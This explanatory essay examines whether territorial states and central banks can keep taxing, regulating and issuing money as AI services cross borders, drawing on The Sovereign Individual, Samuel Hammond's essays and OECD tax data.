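# Will nation-states and central banks survive automation that crosses borders?

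## What do states and central banks need in order to function?

A state taxes and regulates the people, firms and property inside its borders, and in most countries a central bank issues the currency. Artificial intelligence fits this arrangement awkwardly, because a company in one country can own an AI system, run it on computers in a second and sell its work to customers in a third. Some writers expect such technology to dissolve the territorial state, while others expect governments to keep control through borders, markets, courts and physical infrastructure. Judging between these views requires knowing what a government must be able to do and how much of that depends on physical location.

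### State, sovereignty and capacity

The standard definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly "of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". He defined the state by its means because he thought its ends could not define it. Others, such as parents and security guards, may use force only as far as the state allows. Weber did not think force was the state's normal tool, and most people pay their taxes without police coming to collect them. A territorial state is a government that claims final authority, backed by force, over everyone and everything within fixed borders.

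That authority is called sovereignty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives its core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory", where authority means a right to command and not just the power to coerce. People fall under a sovereign because of where they are, whatever their language, religion or family. Other states recognise a country's sovereignty and keep out of its internal affairs. A state can be sovereign over some matters but not others, as many members of the European Union are sovereign over defence but not over their currencies or trade policy. The system of sovereign states is conventionally dated to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, though a number of scholars now reject that date. States came to cover the whole land surface of the globe only in the mid-twentieth century.

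People may not obey a government that has the right to command them, so it also needs state capacity, the practical ability to collect taxes, enforce rules and deliver services. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman divide state capacity into the capacity to extract revenue, to coerce and to administer, and find that the three were closely correlated across countries between 1960 and 2015. They also warn against inferring capacity from policy, because a government that taxes little may be unable to tax more or may have chosen not to.

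### Taxing, regulating and issuing money

Cross-border automation calls into question the powers to tax, to regulate and to issue money. To use any of these powers on someone, a government needs to know who did what, to have that person or something they own within reach, and to have a penalty they believe it will impose. Hanson and Sigman list much the same requirements for taxation and add trustworthy officials to handle the money.

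Wages meet all these conditions unusually well. Employers report each salary to the tax office and withhold the tax before paying the worker, and they have premises and bank accounts that the government can reach. In the United States, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the misreporting rate is 1 per cent for wages and salaries. It is about 55 per cent for income on which the tax office gets little or no information from third parties, such as some rents, royalties and small-business earnings. Taxpayers face the same law and penalties in both cases, so much of the difference is probably due to the information the tax office receives.

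These figures are least reliable for the activities that matter most to this question. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) acknowledges that the agency's projections cannot fully represent non-compliance in foreign activities and digital assets. The agency also had no compliance data yet for individual under-reporting in 2022, so it assumed that people behaved as they had in 2014–2016.

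Regulation depends on the same conditions. A city can close a dirty restaurant because the kitchen is in the city. A regulator may know exactly what a foreign supplier's software does but have nothing to seize, because the supplier has no office, staff or bank account in the country. The regulator then has to act on something local, such as the customer, the bank that handles the payment or the network that carries the traffic.

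A government can require people to pay taxes in its currency, but it has much more trouble making them save in it. The central bank is in charge of money and has three main jobs.

A central bank's first task is to issue the money banks use to settle with one another. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the first bank owes the second. The central bank clears the debt by moving balances, called reserves, from the first bank's account to the second's. Only the central bank can create reserves, and it does so by crediting an account.

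The central bank also sets a short-term interest rate. If it pays 3 per cent on reserves overnight, a bank has little reason to lend to anyone else overnight for 2.5 per cent. Other short-term rates therefore tend to move with the rate on reserves, and they influence the rates on mortgages and business loans. Higher rates tend to reduce spending, which slows the rise in prices.

In a crisis, a bank may hold sound loans that will be repaid over twenty years while its depositors want their money immediately. The central bank can stop the run by lending to the bank against those loans, and it cannot run out of its own currency. If the depositors want dollars, however, any central bank other than the US Federal Reserve can run out of them.

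Monetary sovereignty is a state's ability to issue its own currency and steer interest rates and prices in it. It depends on banks that the state can license, inspect and shut, and on a public that keeps using the currency for wages, prices and debts. If residents save and pay in a foreign currency instead, which economists call currency substitution, the central bank may operate as before but have little effect on interest rates and prices.

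### Where the revenue comes from

The best comparable figures come from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. According to *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), OECD members' tax revenue averaged 34.1 per cent of national output in 2024, the highest level on record. The breakdown by type of tax is for 2023. The averages are unweighted, so Luxembourg counts for as much as the United States.

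| Share of tax revenue, 2023 (%) | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Corporate income tax | Consumption taxes | Property taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.2 | 5.1 |
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 2.5 |
| Denmark | 57.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 28.2 | 3.9 |
| Ireland | 31.1 | 15.6 | 21.5 | 26.2 | 4.6 |
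| Chile | 9.3 | 5.6 | 25.3 | 54.2 | 6.5 |

Taxes on wages probably supply roughly 40 to 45 per cent of total revenue in the average OECD country. The OECD's *Personal and property taxes* puts labour taxes at about half of revenue, counting personal income tax, social security contributions and payroll taxes. That is somewhat too high, because people also pay personal income tax on dividends, rents and pensions. The OECD (2025) has separated these sources for 29 countries. Employment supplied at least 60 per cent of personal income tax in 24 of them, and capital income supplied less than 5 per cent in ten. The estimate of 40 to 45 per cent assumes that employment typically supplies 60 to 80 per cent of personal income tax.

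The American federal government relies even more heavily on taxing work, since it has no value-added tax (VAT), the general sales tax that most other rich countries charge. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put labour's share of federal revenue at about three quarters. That figure seems to include tax on retirement income, because it matches the sum of payroll taxes (36 per cent of revenue) and all individual income tax (49 per cent) except the roughly one-fifth that comes from business and investment.

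Governments have recently come to rely more on taxing labour. According to the OECD (2025), personal income tax accounted for half of the rise in its members' revenue relative to output between 2011 and 2023. It rose again in 2024 in 28 of the 36 countries with data, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures. In 2025 taxes took 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage, the most since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). Any erosion of wages as a tax base would therefore start when governments depend on them unusually heavily.

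Taxes on profits matter less than public debate suggests. They bring in about an eighth of revenue on average, though more than a fifth in Ireland and nearly a third in Colombia.

Poorer countries have less to lose from a fall in taxable wages, but they also have much less revenue relative to output to begin with. Middle- and low-income countries get over half of their revenue, on average, from taxes on goods and services. The OECD's *Tax revenue context* puts average revenue in 2023 at 31 per cent of output in high-income countries, 19 per cent in middle-income countries and 13 per cent in low-income ones.

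### Who may tax what, and where an AI service is

When income crosses a border, more than one country can claim the right to tax it. Tax law has three basic ways to decide which of them may do so.

Under source taxation, the country where income is produced has the right to tax it. If a French company runs a factory in Poland, Poland taxes the factory's profit.

Residence taxation gives the right to tax income to the country where the recipient lives or, if the recipient is a company, where it is incorporated or managed. A German resident who receives dividends from Canadian shares owes German tax on those dividends.

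Destination taxation lets the customer's country tax a sale. Most VATs follow this principle, so exporters charge no domestic VAT on sales abroad and the importing country charges VAT at its own rate.

Suppose an American company owns an AI model, runs it in a data centre in Norway and sells a contract-drafting service to a law firm in Kenya. The United States taxes the profit under the residence principle, and Kenya taxes the sale under the destination principle. The source principle doesn't clearly point to one country, because the machines that did the drafting are in Norway, but the engineers who made the model may have worked in California, and the company may have assigned the legal rights in it to a subsidiary in another country.

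Regulatory power is divided in a similar way. The United States can give orders to the company and its directors. Norway can inspect the building and cut off its electricity. Kenya has the law firm, the payment, and the clerk whose job the service may replace, but not the company or the machines.

Korinek and Lockwood write that "AI services cross borders effortlessly", and that is what crossing borders means from here on. The service crosses, while the owner, the servers and the user each stay inside some state's territory. A welding robot in a Kenyan factory raises hardly any of these problems, because the machine and its user are both in Kenya even when the factory's owner is not. A model that anyone may download for free is at the other extreme. If the law firm runs such a model on its own computer, the server and the user are in the same place, but the state has no sale to tax and no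 supplier to instruct.

### What would count as surviving

Four outcomes for states and central banks are worth distinguishing, because a yes or no answer about whether they will stay viable is too coarse.

The first is collapse. A state has collapsed when no government can uphold Weber's claim to a monopoly on legitimate force in its territory. A central bank has collapsed when banks and the public stop using its money, even if its offices are still open and staffed.

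A state can lose functions, or much of its capacity to perform them, without its existence coming into doubt. Ecuador adopted the US dollar in 2000. It still taxes and polices its territory, but it no longer sets its own interest rate. A state can also get worse at a function without any change in the law. Sitaraman (2025), in *The Secular Decline of the American State*, argues that since about the time of the moon landings the United States has been getting worse at deciding by law and reason, delivering services, restraining private wrongdoing and reforming its own institutions. Part of his explanation is that a government can dismiss experts far faster than it can recruit and train new ones. Others blame particular presidents or parties, and some conservatives think that a smaller administrative state would govern better.

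In the third outcome, the state survives in a changed form. Public authorities still perform the function, but they do it together or by other means. The euro countries share one central bank, and EU members' national tax offices collect customs duties on the Union's behalf. A country that replaced most of its income tax with a consumption tax would also fit here. A function counts as changed rather than lost if the country's government still has a say in it. Euro members have seats on the council that sets their interest rate, while Ecuador, which uses the US dollar, has no seat at the US Federal Reserve.

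Finally, the state could come out stronger, as has happened before under pressure. In work summarised by the University of Rochester, the political scientists Alexander Lee and Jack Paine collected revenue figures for 18 Western and 76 non-Western countries from the nineteenth century onwards. As late as 1913, Western central governments raised about as much per person as governments elsewhere, and Chile and Uruguay each raised more than any country in Western Europe. Denmark's government already had a great deal of information about its people, but it had little need for more revenue because it had no wars to fight or welfare state to fund. Two world wars created that need, and war debts, wider voting rights and the welfare state then kept taxes up. In 2010–2019, Western governments raised an average of 43 per cent of output, compared with 27 per cent elsewhere.

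These outcomes can differ by power and by country. A government might become very good at taxing AI services while its residents move their savings into digital dollars. A country that hosts the AI companies and data centres may fare quite differently from one that has only the customers.

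## Why do some writers expect technology to end the territorial state?

The best-known argument that technology will destroy the territorial state is older than modern AI. *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the American financier James Dale Davidson and the former Times editor William Rees-Mogg, predicted that microprocessors would "subvert and destroy" the nation-state within a lifetime. Few people paid attention to the book at first, according to Rhodes (2021) in *The march of the sovereign individuals*. It later found a following among technology investors and cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, including the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who wrote a preface for the 2020 edition, and Balaji Srinivasan, who went on to propose online communities that would seek recognition as countries.

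Others had already proposed the central idea. Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, predicted in his 1988 "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" that encryption would let people trade without knowing each other's names and so end governments' ability to tax and control them. In "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" (1996), John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, told governments that they had no sovereignty online. Davidson and Rees-Mogg added a theory of why governments are the size they are.

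### The argument of *The Sovereign Individual*

Davidson and Rees-Mogg took their theory partly from Frederic Lane, a historian of medieval Venice who had studied violence as an economic activity. The theory holds that people use force when they benefit from it. If force brings the greatest returns on a large scale, large governments beat small ones, because they can field bigger armies and tax more land to support them. According to the theory, gunpowder ended feudalism and led to the modern state. One reader's summary, *Sovereign individual*, lists what raises the returns to violence in the theory: good offensive weapons, gunpowder, imbalances in technology, and people who cannot move away. Without these, the theory says, large states lose their advantage to cities, merchant leagues and criminal gangs.

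The second premise is that encryption puts wealth beyond the reach of governments. Soldiers cannot seize money that exists only as numbers behind a secret key, as they could a field or a factory. Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought governments would soon find it almost impossible to tax online transactions. They also expected private "cybermoney" to protect savers from inflation, which they regarded as a tax on anyone who holds a government's currency.

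Third, a person with a portable computer and a satellite link could run almost any information business from any country, and so would no longer have to live in a high-tax country to earn a high income.

From these premises the authors concluded that governments would have to treat residents as customers. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a software designer pays $400,000 a year in tax and would willingly pay $50,000 for the public services she gets. The remaining $350,000 pays for other people. She will put up with this as long as leaving would cost her more than $350,000 a year, counting everything she would miss. In general, a government can charge a mobile person at most

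T = V + C,

where T is the tax, V is what the services are worth to the payer and C is the cost of leaving. Redistribution has to fit inside C. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected encryption and remote work to push C towards zero, which would leave governments able to charge only for services that the payer wants. They forecast that taxing capacity would fall by 50 to 70 per cent, and the welfare state would fail with it.

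They expected authority to overlap rather than pass to a world government, as it did in medieval border regions, where people seldom paid tax and could often choose whose laws to obey. They thought the change would not be peaceful, because desperate governments would sabotage the new technology, confiscate property and even hold rich people to ransom, with support from people "of middle talent" in rich countries who stood to lose. They accepted that governments might succeed in suppressing the technology, which could lead to a new serfdom, but thought this much less likely.

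### Samuel Hammond's version for AI

In *The Sovereign Individual*, the state fails because its best taxpayers leave. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at a Washington think tank, describes how a state could lose its functions even if no one leaves. His fullest account is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation.

Hammond begins by imagining that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could stop caring about privacy, line their walls and underwear with lead, or have the government police the glasses. They could not carry on as before, since each person gains from owning a pair whatever the others do. He thinks AI is close to being such a device, because it can identify people by their walk or work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. A few abusers are enough to make everyone need precautions,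 so he expects more and more places to search people at the entrance, as airports do. The question is whether governments or private owners will do the searching.

Hammond's answer relies on Ronald Coase, the economist who asked in 1937 why firms exist. A company could buy every task from outsiders, but it would have to find them, bargain with them and check their work. Where these transaction costs are high, it is cheaper to employ people and give them orders. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond applies this reasoning to governments. The neighbours of a smoky factory could in principle pay the owner to stop, but thousands of them would first have to find one another, agree on a price and make sure the owner kept the bargain. It is easier for a government to tax the smoke.

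On this view, much of what governments do substitutes for private agreements that would cost too much to make. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* goes further and treats those costs as the chief justification for government intervention. If AI agents can search, negotiate and monitor for almost nothing, private providers can take over. Obadia (2026) also writes, in a programme thesis for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs.

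Hammond's model case is Uber. Cities used to license taxis because a passenger could not judge a stranger's driving or know the fair price. Ride-hailing apps replaced much of this licensing with ratings, tracking and automatic pricing. Hammond writes in his third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that taxis in New York went from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years, and that control of the market moved from a public commission to competing companies. He expects AI underwriters and reputation systems to do the same to the inspection of food, workplaces and products.

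Meanwhile, public bodies would struggle with machine-made paperwork. Hammond thinks ordinary, lawful use of AI could overwhelm courts and agencies, much as hackers in a denial-of-service attack send a server so many requests that it cannot answer the genuine ones. In the Center for Humane Technology's interview *The Narrow Path*, he pictured everyone with an AI lawyer in their pocket, suing one another constantly in courts that still employ human stenographers. Tax inspectors would face AI accountants who make every return more complicated. With the courts jammed, people with a dispute would turn to private arbitrators, even ones who were not especially good, because their AI judges could read all the evidence and rule in an afternoon.

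Hammond put dates on the process, assuming that the American government hardly adapts. Between 2032 and 2035, agencies lose track of the economy, and tax revenue falls as income moves from labour to capital. In the later 2030s, neighbourhoods buy drones and run their own surveillance. After 2040, many cities become company towns, and only scattered self-governing enclaves keep the United States from being a failed state. Elsewhere, he expects some countries to become police states or Gulf-style monarchies and others to become open societies with AI-run administrations, while strong states conquer their failed neighbours.

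Hammond returned to the subject on 11 February 2026 on *ForeCast*, the podcast of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He discussed how falling transaction costs could push towards "privatising the nation-state", and why perfect enforcement of existing laws would be effectively totalitarian. Many laws are bearable only because officials catch few of the people who break them. He also discussed Estonia as a model for governments, since software there can request public services directly from other software. In *the black chord*, a commentary on the interview, the blogger readsfast (2026) describes Hammond's own preference as a kind of technofeudalism, in which people choose between products more than they take part in politics.

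Hammond also suggested that states might come to look more like Dubai than Denmark, and Forethought lists the United Arab Emirates among his topics as a preview of government after scarcity. This example does not fit well with the prediction that the territorial state will end, because a state can treat its residents as customers without giving up any authority over them. The Emirates' rulers decide who may enter, work and stay, and most residents are foreigners without a vote.

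### Does cheaper contracting shrink the state?

Coase's reasoning does not establish which way the boundary will move. AI lowers the cost of reaching private agreements, but it also lowers the cost of running things by government command. The state shrinks only if the first cost falls by more than the second.

Hammond himself cites a case in which the state grew. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, which let them separate the effect of better monitoring from other changes. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials.

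Hammond gives two reasons why AI might have the opposite effect. The American constitution restrains the government more than it restrains companies, so a suspect could refuse an AI lie detector while an employer quietly used one on staff. Companies also adopt AI faster than agencies do. The first reason has little force in China. The second depends on governments staying slow, and they can buy the same software. Hammond accepts in *The Narrow Path* that AI strengthens both the state and society, so his argument depends on which adapts faster.

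Uber is also weaker evidence than it looks. London's transport authority refused to renew the company's licence in 2017 and again in 2019, and Uber had to go to court to keep operating. Private arbitration also depends on the courts, because a state court has to enforce the ruling if the loser ignores it. Companies that depend on the courts in this way leave intact what Weber called the state's monopoly on legitimate force. In most of what Hammond describes before 2040, the state therefore loses functions but doesn't collapse. It would collapse only if private cities had armed guards whom no government could overrule.

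Free negotiation also would not solve every problem that governments now solve by compulsion. Suppose a town's residents are bargaining over who will pay for a park. Each has a reason to understate how much they would enjoy it, and an AI agent that served its owner faithfully would understate it too. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem arises even between one buyer and one seller. If each is uncertain how much the other values the item, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Faster bargaining does not help, because each side still has a reason to hide its valuation. AI might get round this by detecting what people really think, but that ability would also make it very effective for tax inspection.

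Hammond's forecast of flooded courts is more convincing. A Lawfare podcast lists arms races in litigation as one of three bottlenecks that stop AI from cutting legal costs, along with rules on who may practise law and the need for human oversight. If both sides can produce filings for free, each has more filings to answer. The same could happen in private arbitration, which counts partly against Hammond's other forecast, that private contracts will be cheap. Arbitrators can limit this by charging by the page or turning cases away, but a legislature could let courts do the same.

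readsfast thinks talk of a world run by AI bargaining is premature for a different reason. Somebody has to pick whom to deal with, much as an employer picks whom to hire, and people are not very good at hiring. It takes so long to find out whether a choice was right that AI systems cannot easily learn from the results.

### How much does it cost to leave?

The prediction in *The Sovereign Individual* depends on it becoming very easy to leave a country. Remote work makes only one part of leaving easier. A programmer with clients on four continents still has to live somewhere, and may have a spouse with a local job, children at school, ageing parents and a house to sell. By the United Nations' count, about 3.7 per cent of the world's people lived outside their country of birth in 2024, up from 2.9 per cent in 1990. That is still far from a world in which people routinely move to choose their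 government. The very rich are a better test of the theory than the average person, since they can afford several houses and have the most tax to save.

Encryption protects wealth less than Davidson and Rees-Mogg supposed. Nobody can take encrypted money without the secret key, but a judge can jail the owner for refusing to hand it over. They came close to admitting this when they predicted that governments would hold rich people to ransom. A government that can seize a person can also make that person pay tax. Encryption therefore frees people from a state only if they also leave it, and on land they will nearly always arrive in another state, which they need to admit them and protect their property. If their argument is right, territorial states would compete with one another, and small ones may benefit. That competition would strain the welfare state but would not end the territorial state.

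AI may also change who is able to leave. readsfast argues that rulers who no longer need people's labour will have no reason to keep them, so everyone will be free to go. But other countries have least reason to admit people whose labour nobody needs. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected a mobile "cognitive elite" to grow rich from its own ideas. If machines do that thinking instead, more of the income goes to whoever owns the models, chips and data centres, and data centres are harder to move than people.

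Some technologies have concentrated power, in some cases after first scattering it. Hammond points out that printing set off civil wars and uprisings but ultimately drove nation-states to consolidate. Cheap drones could likewise shift the returns to violence in either direction.

### Weyl's criticism and the book's record

In *Sovereign Nonsense*, the economist Glen Weyl (2022) argues that the book is unoriginal and inaccurate, and that its admirers are insincere. He traces its technical forecasts to a 1979 paper by the internet pioneer J. C. R. Licklider and to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), and its politics to Silicon Valley's followers of Ayn Rand. He may well be right about these origins, but they don't make the forecasts wrong.

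Weyl's charge of inaccuracy is more damaging. Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrote that Peru had the world's fastest growth in 1994, after its president had shut down congress, but Weyl ranks it ninth. They also predicted that governments would lose the ability to redistribute income. Weyl looked at how much taxes and transfers reduced inequality in 24 rich countries from 2005 onwards and found no overall trend. The effect grew in a few countries, such as Ireland, and declined modestly in Japan and the United States. He adds that government revenue had hardly changed as a share of national income. Weyl makes mistakes too. He says that Canada's debt has never exceeded its annual output, but it did in 2020 on the International Monetary Fund's gross measure, which includes the provinces.

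Weyl also objects that the authors treat the state as a seller of protection and ignore public goods, such as the research that produced the internet. If well-run courts, healthy workers and public research are worth a great deal to a rich person, V is large, and a government can charge her a lot before she thinks of moving. He also complains that they never consider how AI might centralise power.

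The charge of insincerity is the weakest. Weyl notes that Thiel funded Palantir, which sells surveillance technology to governments, and backed nationalist politicians. He infers from this that the book's followers are deliberately stirring up reactionary politics to hasten the state's collapse. But Palantir was also a good investment, and readers' motives don't show whether a book's forecasts are right.

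A defender can reply that the authors expected their revolution to take a lifetime, and that they foresaw digital money, remote work and a nationalist backlash. They also predicted that governments would fight back, so the defender can argue that a burst of state power during the transition does not refute them. But if strong states and weak states both confirm the theory, only its specific forecasts can test it.

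| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people can sell their work from anywhere | Remote work became routine in many office jobs after 2020 | Came true |
| People who lose out in rich countries turn to nationalism | Rhodes counts this among the book's successes, though the welfare state has not collapsed as the authors expected | Mostly came true |
| By 2025 the online economy has many millions of participants, some worth over $10 billion, and pays no tax | The participants and the fortunes arrived, and so did taxes on online business | Partly came true |
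| Private digital money, backed by gold, takes over from national currencies | Cryptocurrencies arrived, mostly without gold behind them. In 2022 Weyl put blockchain payments at $1–15 billion a day, against about a trillion dollars a day in foreign-exchange trades involving the dollar | Partly came true |
| Canada, Belgium and Italy break up | None did, and Italy's Northern League became a national party | Failed |
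| By 2025 it is evident that superstates such as China, the United States and the European Union cannot work | Britain left the EU in 2020, but all three are still in place | Failed |
| Crime rises as small-scale violence pays better | The rate of violent crime in the United States fell by about two-fifths between 1997 and 2024 | Failed there |

*The Sovereign Individual* predicted technology better than it predicted technology's effect on governments. Its failed forecast on crime is an especially serious problem for the argument, because the forecast follows from the book's first premise. If information technology lowers the returns to large-scale violence and raises the returns to small-scale violence, street crime and gangs should have flourished in the most computerised countries. The best example in the book's defence is ransomware, in which a small gang locks a hospital's computers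 from thousands of miles away and demands payment in cryptocurrency. But even these gangs need somewhere to live, and many operate from Russia, where the authorities have mostly left them alone as long as their victims are abroad.

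## Has the internet weakened governments' power to tax?

Davidson and Rees-Mogg forecast that governments would lose 50 to 70 per cent of their taxing capacity. So far, over about thirty years of commercial internet use, tax revenue in rich countries has risen. The OECD average was 30.8 per cent of national output in 1990, 32.9 per cent in 2000 and 34.1 per cent in 2024. The forecast fall would have left it at roughly 10 to 16 per cent. Even Mexico, which collects the least of any OECD member, raised 18.3 per cent.

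| OECD average, % of national output | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxes | 32.9 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| Personal income tax | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Corporate income tax | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Social security contributions | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| VAT | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Property taxes | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Of the taxes in the table, the one on company profits grew most, although profits should be among the easiest things to move. Governments raised this money while charging companies much lower rates. According to the OECD's *Statutory corporate income tax rates*, its members' average headline rate fell from 32.3 per cent in 2000 to 24.1 per cent in 2025. Of 145 countries and territories, 114 had a lower rate in 2025 than in 2000 and 16 had a higher one. Much of the fall came from tax competition, in which governments lower taxes to attract or keep mobile people, firms or capital. The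 fall has stopped. The worldwide average was 21.2 per cent in both 2020 and 2026, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026).

### How revenue held up while rates fell

Corporate tax revenue can hold steady as tax rates fall if profits grow about as fast. Wier and Zucman (2022), in *Global Profit Shifting, 1975-2019*, found roughly this pattern. Corporate profits rose from about 15 per cent of world income to nearly 20 per cent over those years, while the share of profits that companies paid in tax fell by about a third. Revenue stagnated relative to world income. Had that share not fallen, revenue would have risen by a third relative to world income.

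Some of the extra profit came from businesses that became corporations, so governments now collect corporate tax on earnings that they once taxed as the owner's personal income. Many governments also cut deductions when they cut rates.

Steady revenue is therefore weaker evidence of government power than it appears. Governments took a smaller share of profits, but revenue stayed steady because profits were booming. They raised most of the rest from taxes on wages and spending, which are harder to move abroad.

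### What the averages hide

Tax revenue was a larger share of output in 2024 than in 2000 in 27 of the 38 OECD countries, using 2023 figures for Australia and Japan. The share fell from 28.3 to 25.6 per cent in the United States. *The Starving State*, a 2020 essay by Stiglitz, Tucker and Zucman, called the American decline unique in modern history among wealthy nations, but OECD figures show a much larger fall in Sweden, from 50.0 to 41.4 per cent. Both countries chose to cut taxes, and Sweden still collects far more than most. Ireland's share fell from 30.8 to 21.7 per cent, largely because multinationals moved valuable patents and other assets there on paper in 2015, which caused a jump in its measured output.

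Poorer countries collect much less. The OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026) gives averages of 19.7 per cent of output for Asia and the Pacific, 21.7 per cent for Latin America and the Caribbean and, for 2023, 16.1 per cent for Africa. These averages are also unweighted, and some countries, including very populous ones, collect even less. *OECD: Indonesia's Tax Ratio Remains Third Lowest in Asia-Pacific* (Ratri, 2026) lists Indonesia at 11.8 per cent, Timor-Leste at 10.0 and Bangladesh at 6.7.

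Comparing taxes as a share of GDP also understates the gap in revenue per person. Bangladesh's government raises roughly $170 a year for each resident, and Denmark's raises more than $30,000. Singapore collects only 13.4 per cent of GDP by choice, but few would say Bangladesh's low ratio is a choice.

This gap is decades older than the internet, so the internet did not cause it, and on some measures the gap is closing. Asia-Pacific revenue rose relative to output for the fourth year in a row in 2024. Corporate tax in low-income countries rose from 0.8 per cent of output in 2000 to 3.1 per cent in 2023, close to the 3.6 per cent in high-income countries.

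### How companies shift profits

Profit shifting means recording profits in a low-tax country when the activity that produced them took place elsewhere. Suppose a drug company makes €100 million in profit a year in its home country, which taxes profits at 30 per cent. It owes €30 million in tax.

1. While the drug is still in trials and nobody knows what it is worth, the company sells the patent cheaply to a subsidiary in a country that taxes profits at 5 per cent.
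2. The drug succeeds, and the subsidiary charges the parent €80 million a year in royalties for using the patent.
3. The parent deducts the royalties as a business expense. Its taxable profit falls to €20 million and its tax to €6 million.
4. The subsidiary pays 5 per cent on the €80 million, which is €4 million.

The group now pays €10 million in tax instead of €30 million, without having moved any of its scientists. Companies can get a similar result by having the low-tax subsidiary lend to the others at high interest, or by mispricing the goods that subsidiaries sell to one another.

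Tax law tries to prevent this profit shifting by requiring related companies to charge each other what strangers would pay. An inspector can look up the price of a tonne of steel, but a drug patent that has never been sold to an outside company has no market price to check. The internet did not create this way of shifting profits, which works as well with a coffee chain's logo as with a search algorithm. But digital companies have an unusually large share of their value in assets they can move by signing a contract.

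Wier and Zucman estimate that multinationals moved $969 billion in profits to tax havens in 2019. That was 37 per cent of all the profits multinationals booked outside their home countries, up from less than 2 per cent in the 1970s. UNU-WIDER's *New global estimates on profits in tax havens* puts the lost tax at about €250 billion. Nobody can observe shifted profits directly, so Wier and Zucman estimate them by comparing profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, local firms made about €0.50 of profit for every euro they paid in wages, while foreign-owned firms made about €8. Wier and Zucman assume that without profit shifting the foreign-owned firms would have the same ratio of profits to wages as the local ones, and count the excess as shifted.

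In earlier work with Thomas Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman found that differences in industry, equipment or research spending did not explain the gap in reported profitability between foreign and local firms in Ireland. Such differences could have made the foreign firms really more profitable, since many of them make drugs and computer chips while local firms include builders and shops.

*Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (Garcia-Bernardo and Janský, 2021) reached a similar total from different data. It used reports in which large multinationals must list their profits, taxes and staff by country, and estimated how much more profit companies book in low-tax countries than their workforce and assets there would predict. It estimated that companies shifted more than $850 billion in 2017, which cost other countries $200–300 billion in tax. Reported profit was about $30,000 to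 $50,000 per employee wherever companies paid an effective rate above 10 per cent, and rose sharply below that rate. This is probably because a tax-avoidance structure costs a lot to set up but little to use, so a company that has paid for one may as well send its profits where the tax is lowest.

The estimates are much less certain for individual countries than for the world. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský estimate that Britain either loses profits to other countries or gains them, depending on the method they use.

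Profit shifting has seriously reduced tax revenue but come nowhere near causing it to collapse. Wier and Zucman estimate that it costs governments about 10 per cent of their corporate tax revenue. Corporate tax supplies about an eighth of all revenue in the average OECD country, so a typical loss there would be a little over 1 per cent of total revenue. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský find that poorer countries lose a larger share of their revenue, while rich countries collect most of the tax on profits shifted from other countries.

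### What happened to secret bank accounts

Companies mostly shift profits legally, but rich individuals have often broken the law by hiding money from their own tax office in foreign accounts. Stiglitz and colleagues put the amount hidden in tax havens at about 8 per cent of the world's household financial wealth.

For a long time, a government seeking account information from a tax haven had to name the person it was asking about, which was little help when it did not know whom to name. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent charge on certain payments from America unless they reported their American customers. The OECD then drew up a similar standard for other countries, and the first of them began using it in 2017. Each bank works out where its customers are resident for tax and reports the balance and income of each account to its own government,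 which sends the information to the customer's government every year. More than 100 countries now take part.

The Common Reporting Standard, under which countries exchange data on foreigners' bank accounts, appears to have reduced offshore tax evasion. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households still held wealth worth about a tenth of world output in havens, but that only about a quarter of it was escaping tax. About a decade earlier, owners had declared very little of their wealth in havens. The estimate of a quarter is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how well banks follow the rules. However, bank data also suggest a decline. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found in 2020 that foreigners' deposits in havens fell by more than a tenth after the standard came in.

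They also found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which has not joined the OECD standard and sends other governments much less information than it demands from them. The standard also mostly excludes houses and works of art. Even so, the prediction that computers would hide wealth from the state has probably failed most clearly here, because tax offices could never have matched millions of foreign accounts to taxpayers on paper.

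### Do rich people leave when taxes rise?

People who can no longer hide their wealth can still move abroad with it. The best evidence on how many do comes from wealth taxes, since these fall most heavily on people who could afford to live anywhere.

Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues used population records from Sweden and Denmark, which have both abolished their wealth taxes. They compared migration around the reforms among wealthy people and among less wealthy people whom the reforms did not affect. According to the summary in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), they found that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of top wealth-holders by about 2 per cent.

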